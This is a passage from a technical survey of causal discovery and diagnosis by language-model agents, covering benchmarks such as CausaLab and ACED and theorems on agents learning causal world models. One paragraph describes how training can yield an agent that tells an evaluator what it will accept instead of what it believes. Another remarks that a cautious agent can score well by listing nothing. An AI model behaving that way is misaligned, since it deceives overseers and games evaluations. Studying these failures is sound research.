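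Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CausaLab* that experiments helped more. Their agents study imaginary crystals whose properties affect one another and determine a resonance frequency. An agent sees records of earlier crystals and experiments on one crystal, then must predict the frequency of another and submit a causal graph. The experiments are soft interventions because the agent shifts a property's starting value while the property's causes still influence it.

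For systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting had these results:

| Evidence | Correct predictions | F1 for the graph | Submitted arrows that were right | True arrows found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 records | 90% | 0.47 | 99% | 32% |
| 20 records | 92% | 0.47 | 100% | 32% |
| 20 experiments | 82% | 0.31 | 33% | 30% |
| 5 records and 20 experiments | 80% | 0.80 | 89% | 78% |

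Yang and colleagues conclude that a correct prediction doesn't show that the agent has found the mechanism. With records alone, however, almost every arrow the model submitted was right. It found all the arrows into the frequency but left out most of the others. The arrows it found were enough to predict the frequency, because a variable's parents d-separate it from everything upstream. The missing arrows would matter if the agent had to choose which property to change.

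Adding 20 experiments to the five records let the model find most of the remaining arrows. Its predictions became slightly worse, but the difference is only five crystals out of 50. Noise may explain why the two benchmarks gave different results. In CausaLab's main tests the equations hold exactly, so one experiment can reveal an effect, whereas Deb and colleagues' models had to compare groups of noisy numbers.

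Many of the failures in CausaLab came from stopping too soon. The smaller GPT-5-mini left about half of its experiments unused, whether it succeeded or failed, and its failed runs often ended with a theory that contradicted its data. Asking it to check its theory against the data once before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. Giving it the results of well-chosen experiments raised accuracy to 90% but made its graphs slightly less accurate.

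### Asking a model about experiments nobody has done

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, offer a theoretical explanation for language models' poor results. They consider a model that must judge a claim about the graph from a list of correlations and independences. The list grows with the square of the number of variables, while the part that decides the answer may be only a few words. They prove that if training leaves the model's way of comparing texts almost unchanged, the gap between its scores for a right and a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the number of variables grows. The theorem depends on this assumption about training, and it doesn't apply to an agent that passes the list to an ordinary graph-learning program.

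In the paper's own method, the language model proposes candidate graphs. A separate program then picks questions on which the candidates disagree, such as "does C change if someone sets A?", and the model answers them. After each answer, the program multiplies each graph's probability by 0.9 if the graph predicted that answer and by 0.1 if it did not, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two graphs start out equally likely, one answer moves them to 90% and 10%, and a second answer favouring the same graph moves them to about 99% and 1%.

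Splitting the problem into small questions raised GLM-5.1's F1 score from 34.2 to 93.2 on Corr2Cause, an existing test with up to six variables. A smaller model trained on more than 200,000 examples had scored 92.0.

But nobody carries out the experiments. The model infers its answers from the same list, so they can't add information the list lacks. Roy and Parbhoo illustrate their method with a chain and a fork that have the same links and no collider. The two graphs are therefore Markov equivalent, although Roy and Parbhoo deny this at one point. Only a real experiment could distinguish them. Corr2Cause doesn't require telling them apart, because the task is to decide whether a claim holds in every graph that fits the list.

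Roy and Parbhoo also report that GLM-5.1 was right more than 80% of the time on a new test with 7 to 24 variables, compared with 52% for a fine-tuned model. The correct answer to every question in that test is "no", so a program that always said no would score 100%. The result is weak evidence that the method can find large graphs.

### A graph from people and numbers from a model

People can also draw the graph themselves and use a language model to fill in the probability tables. Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, did this for clinics in India that offer Ayurveda, a traditional form of medicine. The clinics want to know what makes people with diabetes intend to consult an Ayurvedic doctor. The researchers chose eight variables and based the arrows on theories in health psychology.

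The tables needed 99 independent numbers. Rahul and Chowdhury had Gemini 2.5 Flash invent 100 varied customers and then estimate every probability from each customer's point of view. They discarded the highest and lowest tenth of the estimates and averaged the rest. This took 8,601 calls to the model and about two hours, and it cost roughly $6. The researchers could inspect the tables and correct any implausible numbers.

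In the finished network, 53% of people have a high intention to consult an Ayurvedic doctor. The effects of two variables depend heavily on whether the agent observes or sets them.

| | High intention, if observed | High intention, if set |
|---|---|---|
| Confident of following the treatment | 84% | 54% |
| Highly influenced by other people | 43% | 61% |

Confident people tend to have a favourable attitude to Ayurveda already, and this attitude also affects their intention. Giving people confidence without changing their attitude therefore gains only about one percentage point. The gain may also be small because confidence makes people less open to influence, which in this network lowers their intention. Setting both variables together gains about 15 points, which would fit this explanation.

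Rahul and Chowdhury recommend that clinics build confidence and win over the people around their patients. But the variable "highly influenced by other people" doesn't specify what those people want. A relative who distrusts Ayurveda can also be highly influential, so the variable has the same problem as total cholesterol. A campaign to win over families would change whether they encourage or discourage treatment, which the network doesn't record.

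Nobody has compared the network with real customers. Rahul and Chowdhury drew 100,000 simulated people from the tables and re-estimated the tables from that sample, which could only return roughly the numbers Gemini had supplied. They also checked the network against eleven expectations from the psychological literature, and seven held, but Gemini may well have learned those expectations from the same literature. Rahul and Chowdhury suggest treating Gemini's tables as a starting point and updating them with survey data from real patients.

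## Language-model agents asked to diagnose and repair a failing system

A thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the house. But if it is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it chills the room, because each drop in temperature makes it turn on the cooling. *Math for AI safety* gives this as an example of a device that reaches its goal only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. Language-model agents also start work without a causal network from their designers, and the systems they work on change. Whether they need to have learned such a network depends on how wide a range of changes they must handle.

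### What an agent must know to cope with changes

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal Bayesian network of that environment. This holds regardless of how the agent was trained. The theorem is the basis for the earlier example of an observer who learns about the sprinkler owner's network by watching when the owner waters.

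The changes are local interventions. Each applies a fixed rule to a variable's own value, such as setting it to a constant or turning every "yes" into a "no". An experimenter can also mix two interventions, making one with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. She tells the agent what she has done but does not let it practise under the new conditions.

The proof relies on the points where the agent's decision changes. For example, in the sprinkler network, the wet season has a probability of 50%, and rain has a probability of 60% in the wet season and 10% in the dry season. Each morning, an agent that cannot see the season decides whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it reduces the agent's utility by 3, and getting wet without it reduces utility by 10, so the agent should carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 30%.

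Suppose that the weather is simulated, so the experimenter can set any variable. She makes the season wet with probability q and otherwise prevents rain. An agent with the right network puts the chance of rain at 0.6q, so it starts carrying the umbrella at q = 0.5. An observer who knows the costs but not the weather can try different values of q until she finds this point. She then solves

q × P(rain | do(season = wet)) = 0.3

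and gets 60%.

For the dry season the experimenter needs a different mixture, because rain is so unlikely that the agent would leave the umbrella at home whatever the value of q. She makes the season dry with probability q and otherwise makes it rain. The agent stops carrying the umbrella at q = 7/9, which gives a 10% chance of rain in the dry season. The chance of rain differs between the two seasons, so the season affects the rain, and the rain can't affect the season because the graph has no cycles. Finally, the experimenter leaves the season alone and prevents rain with probability 1 − q. The agent switches at q = 6/7, so the overall chance of rain is 35%, which means the wet season must have a probability of 50%.

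The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the payoff to their causes. It recovers every arrow and table among the variables that influence the payoff. The sprinkler has no effect on whether the agent gets wet, so we can't learn anything about it from how the agent uses its umbrella.

An agent that had learned the reversed network, with an arrow from rain to season, would do just as well on ordinary days, because both networks fit the same records. But if the experimenter made the season dry, this agent would still put the probability of rain at 35%. It would carry the umbrella, for a loss of 3, when the average loss from leaving it at home would be only 1.

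The observer learns less from a less careful agent. If the agent's decisions can be up to 0.3 worse than the best ones, it might start carrying the umbrella anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55. The observer could then conclude only that the chance of rain in the wet season is between 55% and 67%. Richens and Everitt prove that the observer's error grows in proportion to the agent's regret while the regret is small, and that the observer may miss weak arrows. They also prove a converse, that an agent with an accurate network can choose well under any soft intervention and for any payoff that depends on the network's variables.

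The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as one where a variable changes the payoff's spread but never its average, so no decision depends on that variable.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's most important restriction is that the decision must not affect the variables that determine the payoff. Carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, and labelling an image does not change the image, so both decisions satisfy this restriction. The theorem doesn't cover most of the decisions in which a causal network is useful, such as turning on a sprinkler, which wets the pavement, or a mechanic's repair, which changes the machine.

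Richens and Everitt expected that the restriction only simplified the proof. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gave an algorithm that works without it for perfectly optimal agents. The observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects and what else causes them, and the algorithm does not recover those variables' probability tables. In the sprinkler owner's case, it would omit the table for wet pavement. The later *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) applies the approach to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of its environment.

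The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the agent can cope with local interventions on every variable in the environment and every mixture of those interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes must still have learned part of the network. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a new treatment needs to know how that treatment affects diseases and symptoms, but perhaps not much else.

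Even a perfectly robust agent need not store anything that looks like a graph. The theorem shows that an observer could work out the network from the agent's decisions, and in principle a huge list of the right decision for every possible change would meet its conditions. *Math for AI safety* also distinguishes between a model implied by an agent's behaviour and one the agent represents internally. It lists an open problem of how many trials an observer would need if she saw only individual decisions and not the agent's exact policy.

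The observer also has to know what the agent wants. Suppose the agent with the umbrella assigns a loss of only 6 to getting wet. It will carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 50%, and in the first experiment it will switch at q = 5/6. An observer who assumed a loss of 10 would conclude that the agent puts the chance of rain in the wet season at 36%, when the agent actually puts it at 60%. An observer could easily make this mistake with a trained agent, because two different goals can produce the same behaviour in training.

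Asking the agent for its beliefs may not solve this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers a developer who rewards answers that an evaluator judges true. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not favour one capable agent over another, it may produce an agent that says what the evaluator would accept instead of what it believes. Feedback on behaviour alone can't rule this out.

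### Agents with goals that take many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent pursuing many different goals in an unchanging environment must have learned how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The observer again looks for a switch in the agent's choices.

Suppose that pressing a button starts a pump 70% of the time. The observer offers a robot two goals, and the robot's first action commits it to one of them. The first goal is for the pump to start at most k times in 100 presses, and the second is for it to start more than k times. A capable robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so it switches from the second to the first when k reaches about 70. For goals with up to n steps, the error in a probability p that the observer estimates in this way is at most

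√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here δ measures how far the agent can fall short, so an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves every goal with at least 90% of the best possible probability. With n = 101 and p = 0.7, the error is at most 7 percentage points for this agent and at most about 20 points for one with δ = 0.9. Longer goals reduce the error even for agents that usually fail. In 10,000 presses, one of the robot's two goals is almost certain to succeed unless k is very close to 7,000, so even a poor agent has to switch near that value.

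An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need such a model, because its choices show only which action is better, not by how much. In simulations with 20 states and five actions, the method also worked for agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, and the average error fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, so randomising does not let an agent avoid learning about its environment. For agents that randomise, the result holds only if δ is below one-half, and the observer's estimates are less accurate.

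An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with changes in its environment. If a robot knows that pressing a switch usually turns on both a lamp and a fan, it can plan with that knowledge without knowing whether the fan's circuit powers the lamp. It needs to know about the wiring only if someone removes the fan, which could cut power to the lamp.

### Twenty-five controls and fifteen experiments

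These proofs don't show that current language models are robust enough to need a causal network. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well the models cope by breaking simulated production systems, a set called ACED-REPAIR, and asking the models to repair them. This task is harder than the one in Richens and Everitt's theorem because nobody tells the agent what has changed.

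Each system in the benchmark has a hidden causal model and a realistic story from one of ten fields, such as fish farming, battery manufacturing or hospital care. Output has fallen, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. It can adjust about 25 controls and measure 26 signals. Some controls, which Chen and colleagues call levers, act on the cause of the problem. Others relieve the symptoms, do harm or have no effect. The names are realistic, but the benchmark assigns the controls' roles at random, so an agent that relies on what it knows about fish or batteries will often make mistakes.

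In one system, a greenhouse waters its plants about 12 times a day, when 25.6 times would be best. This makes a micronutrient unavailable and damages the leaves. Three treatments reduce the damage without removing the cause, and three other controls lower the yield if the agent turns them up too far. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because all three depend on when the greenhouse planted each batch, which nobody recorded. Correcting the watering raises the weekly yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre.

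The agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It can also write and run code to analyse the data. At each turn it sees the initial report, the result of its last action and any notes it wrote for itself.

The simulator applies the recommended fix and calculates its benefit:

benefit = (outcome with the agent's fix − outcome with no fix) / (outcome with the best fix − outcome with no fix)

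Here, "outcome" means the true outcome, which can differ from the one the agent sees. A fix passes if its benefit is at least 0.9. If correcting the watering is the best fix for the greenhouse, a recommendation must raise the yield to at least 1,005 grams to pass.

The agent also has to explain the fault. It names a signal that reveals the hidden cause, lists the signals that correlate with the outcome but don't cause it, and states whether raising each lever helps or harms. The explanation's score is the average over these items, and the passing score is 0.8. In a system with one lever, an explanation that names the wrong signal fails. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

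### Nine structures that defeat simple correlations

Each system has one of nine causal structures. In all nine, an agent that picked a fix from correlations and never tested it would usually fail. Most of these structures have appeared in earlier cases. For instance, a confounded reversal misleads the agent in the same way as the overall success rates for kidney stones.

| Structure | What misleads the agent | What a fix requires | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
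|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A signal that shares a hidden cause with the outcome looks like a cause | Changing the setting further upstream | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Selection | The passive records leave out some units | Comparing experiments instead | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the wrong sign | Moving a control in the direction that looks harmful | 56% | 39% | 38% |
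| Instrument only | The cause is hidden, and only one setting affects it | Finding that setting and the right dose | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | Ignoring that control | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Dose window | Raising a control helps only up to a point | Finding the best dose | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | Using both | 61% | 50% | 3% |
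| Competing causes | Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | Fixing both | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group of units and harms the other | Treating only the right group, and fixing a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of attempts in which the model fixed the system, whether or not its explanation was right. The two GPT models tried six systems of each kind three times each, so 6% is one success in 18 attempts. Opus tried 60 systems of each kind once each.

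Chen and colleagues tested 12 language models on 54 systems. They accepted GPT-6 Astra's answers for 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol's for 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's for 17%, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%. Judged on the fix alone, Astra passed on 53% of the systems, Sol on 44% and Opus on 38%.

No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with competing causes or a hidden subtype. When a system had competing causes, the agents rarely recommended a fix for both. In three of the hidden-subtype systems, Opus worked out exactly which units to treat but left out the fix for the second cause. The agents behaved somewhat as if they assumed, like the printer planner, that a system has only one fault.

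The GPT models fixed at least half of the synergy pairs, so they can combine controls when they have to. The difference may be that one control alone achieves little in a synergy pair, so the agent keeps looking. When two causes compete, correcting one brings a real improvement, which the agent may take as a sign that it has finished. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### Where the investigations stopped

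The simulator can score every experiment as if it were the agent's final recommendation, so Chen and colleagues could record how far each investigation got. The figures come from each model's first run.

| | Tested a lever by itself | Tested it in the helpful direction | Tried a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
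| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 63% | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 43% | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

The GPT models nearly always found a control that affected the problem and moved it in the right direction, but they then failed to repair almost half of the systems, mostly because they missed a second control or the right setting. Opus more often failed at the start. In 41% of systems it never tested such a control by itself, although changing several controls at once did not count as a test, even if the agent learned something from the result. Gemini found the right direction more often than Opus but then hardly ever found a fix that worked.

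Agents that had tried a working fix went on to recommend it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. This is compatible with the theorems, which concern agents that cope with many different changes. An agent can repair one system once by trying controls until the output recovers, without knowing why the last one worked. The missing explanation would matter if the system failed again in a different way.

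### More memory and more experiments

An agent that has to rely on its own notes can lose evidence it has already gathered. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents the full history of the investigation, Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B's from 4% to 19%. Opus fixed 52% of systems, up from 39%, but its acceptance rate barely changed. Sol and Haiku did not clearly improve.

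Opus also did better with more experiments. Doubling the budget from 15 to 30 experiments raised its acceptance rate from 17% to 30%, while cutting the budget to eight lowered its fix rate from 39% to 26%.

These changes are hard to distinguish from chance. Sol's acceptance rates in three identical runs were 43%, 22% and 31%. The same statistical test gives p = 0.02 for Astra's gain from a longer memory and p = 0.003 for the difference between Sol's first two runs, even though nothing had changed between them. The effect of memory is plausible and appeared in three models, but its size is uncertain.

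### A short script does almost as well

Chen and colleagues also wrote simple procedures with the same budget of 15 experiments. One measures a single batch and ranks the controls by how strongly each correlates with the outcome. It tests the top three in both directions, then searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two. Another learns a causal graph with the PC algorithm and tests the controls next to the outcome in the graph.

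| Method | Fixed, 54 systems | Fixed, all 540 systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | not tested |
| Rank by correlation, then test | 51% | 53% |
| Learn a graph, then test | 46% | up to 45% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 36.5% |
| Random controls and doses | 13% | 8% |

The best language model fixed about one more system in 54 than the correlation script. On the full set, the script fixed far more systems than Opus. The script works even in systems designed to make correlations misleading because it uses correlations only to decide what to test. A misleading correlation wastes an experiment or two, and the script tries both directions in case the sign is wrong.

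Learning a graph first did not help here or in the tests on cloud outages. One batch of 400 units may be too small for reliable independence tests among dozens of variables, many of which have hidden common causes.

The scripts had advantages over the agents because they kept all their data in memory and were written by people who knew how the systems worked. But the agents could write code and analyse all the data they had collected, so they could have followed the same procedures. The scripts' success suggests that many of the agents' failures in the easier systems came from searching unsystematically. The scripts could not explain the faults well, however, and neither the correlation script nor the best graph-learning script fixed any system with competing causes or a hidden subtype.

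### When somebody else has asked the right question

In a second set of tasks, ACED-QUERY, the agent answers a specific question about a Bayesian network with 10 to 30 variables. It can request observational data or experiments, but has only four turns. Some questions are about whether one variable affects another, or about a simple probability. Nine of the 17 models tested answered at least 96% of these questions correctly in at least one of three set-ups. The set-ups differed in whether the agent could run code and how it divided up its work.

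In harder tasks, the agent must find all the causes or effects of a variable, or make a decision. One such decision is how a newborn screening programme can detect disorders earlier without more false alarms. The agent has to compare the available interventions on both outcomes. The right choice is an expanded panel of tests, which raises early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and leaves the burden of false alarms almost unchanged.

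| | Repairs accepted | Harder questions, best set-up | Simple questions, best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 77% | 94% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32% | 77% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 94% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 90% | 100% |

Gemini could calculate the effect of a specified intervention, but it almost never repaired a system when it had to decide what to test. The GPT models did much better at repairs and worse at the harder questions. Part of their lower score is due to the set-up, because Astra's score fell from 77% to 41% when it had to plan, analyse and interpret in separate stages. With only four turns, an agent can easily run out of turns before it finishes analysing the data.

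A conventional program that chose its experiments to suit the question scored 96% on the harder tasks, about the same as the best language model. A high score for listing causes and effects is easier to get than it appears, because the correct list is empty in seven of the ten tasks and a cautious agent can get those right by listing nothing.

Decisions with a safety condition, like the one about newborn screening, were the hardest. Together, the models got 45% to 55% of them right, depending on the set-up, compared with at least 71% of every other type of decision. In a version without a turn limit, about a third of the investigations that ended in a wrong answer had already produced evidence that clearly supported the right one.

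### What the failures can and cannot be blamed on

A language-model agent can fail to repair a system for reasons other than poor causal reasoning. It may find the right control but miss the best dose (a search problem), forget an earlier result (a memory problem), or mistake noise for an effect (a statistical problem). Opus tested levers in the helpful direction in only 44% of systems. It might have trusted a confounded correlation, or it might have run out of experiments before trying the other direction. Chen and colleagues point out that they can tell from their records which step an investigation reached, but not why it stopped.

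The systems also differ from real ones in ways that could make an agent look better or worse. The controls have random roles, so an agent can't succeed by recalling a textbook, but a real engineer relies heavily on such knowledge. ACED-REPAIR also lacks the error messages that helped language models in the RCAtlas tests. But an experiment that ruins a batch uses up only one of the agent's 15 attempts, whereas a real factory would lose the goods.

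ACED covers neither measurement error nor systems that change over time, such as the thermostat and the bath. Chen and colleagues argue that agents need explicit support for choosing experiments, keeping track of evidence and combining interventions, but the only ready-made tool they tested for any of these was the longer memory. Telling the agent which control to change, and leaving it to find only the dose, would show how much of its difficulty comes from searching for the right control.
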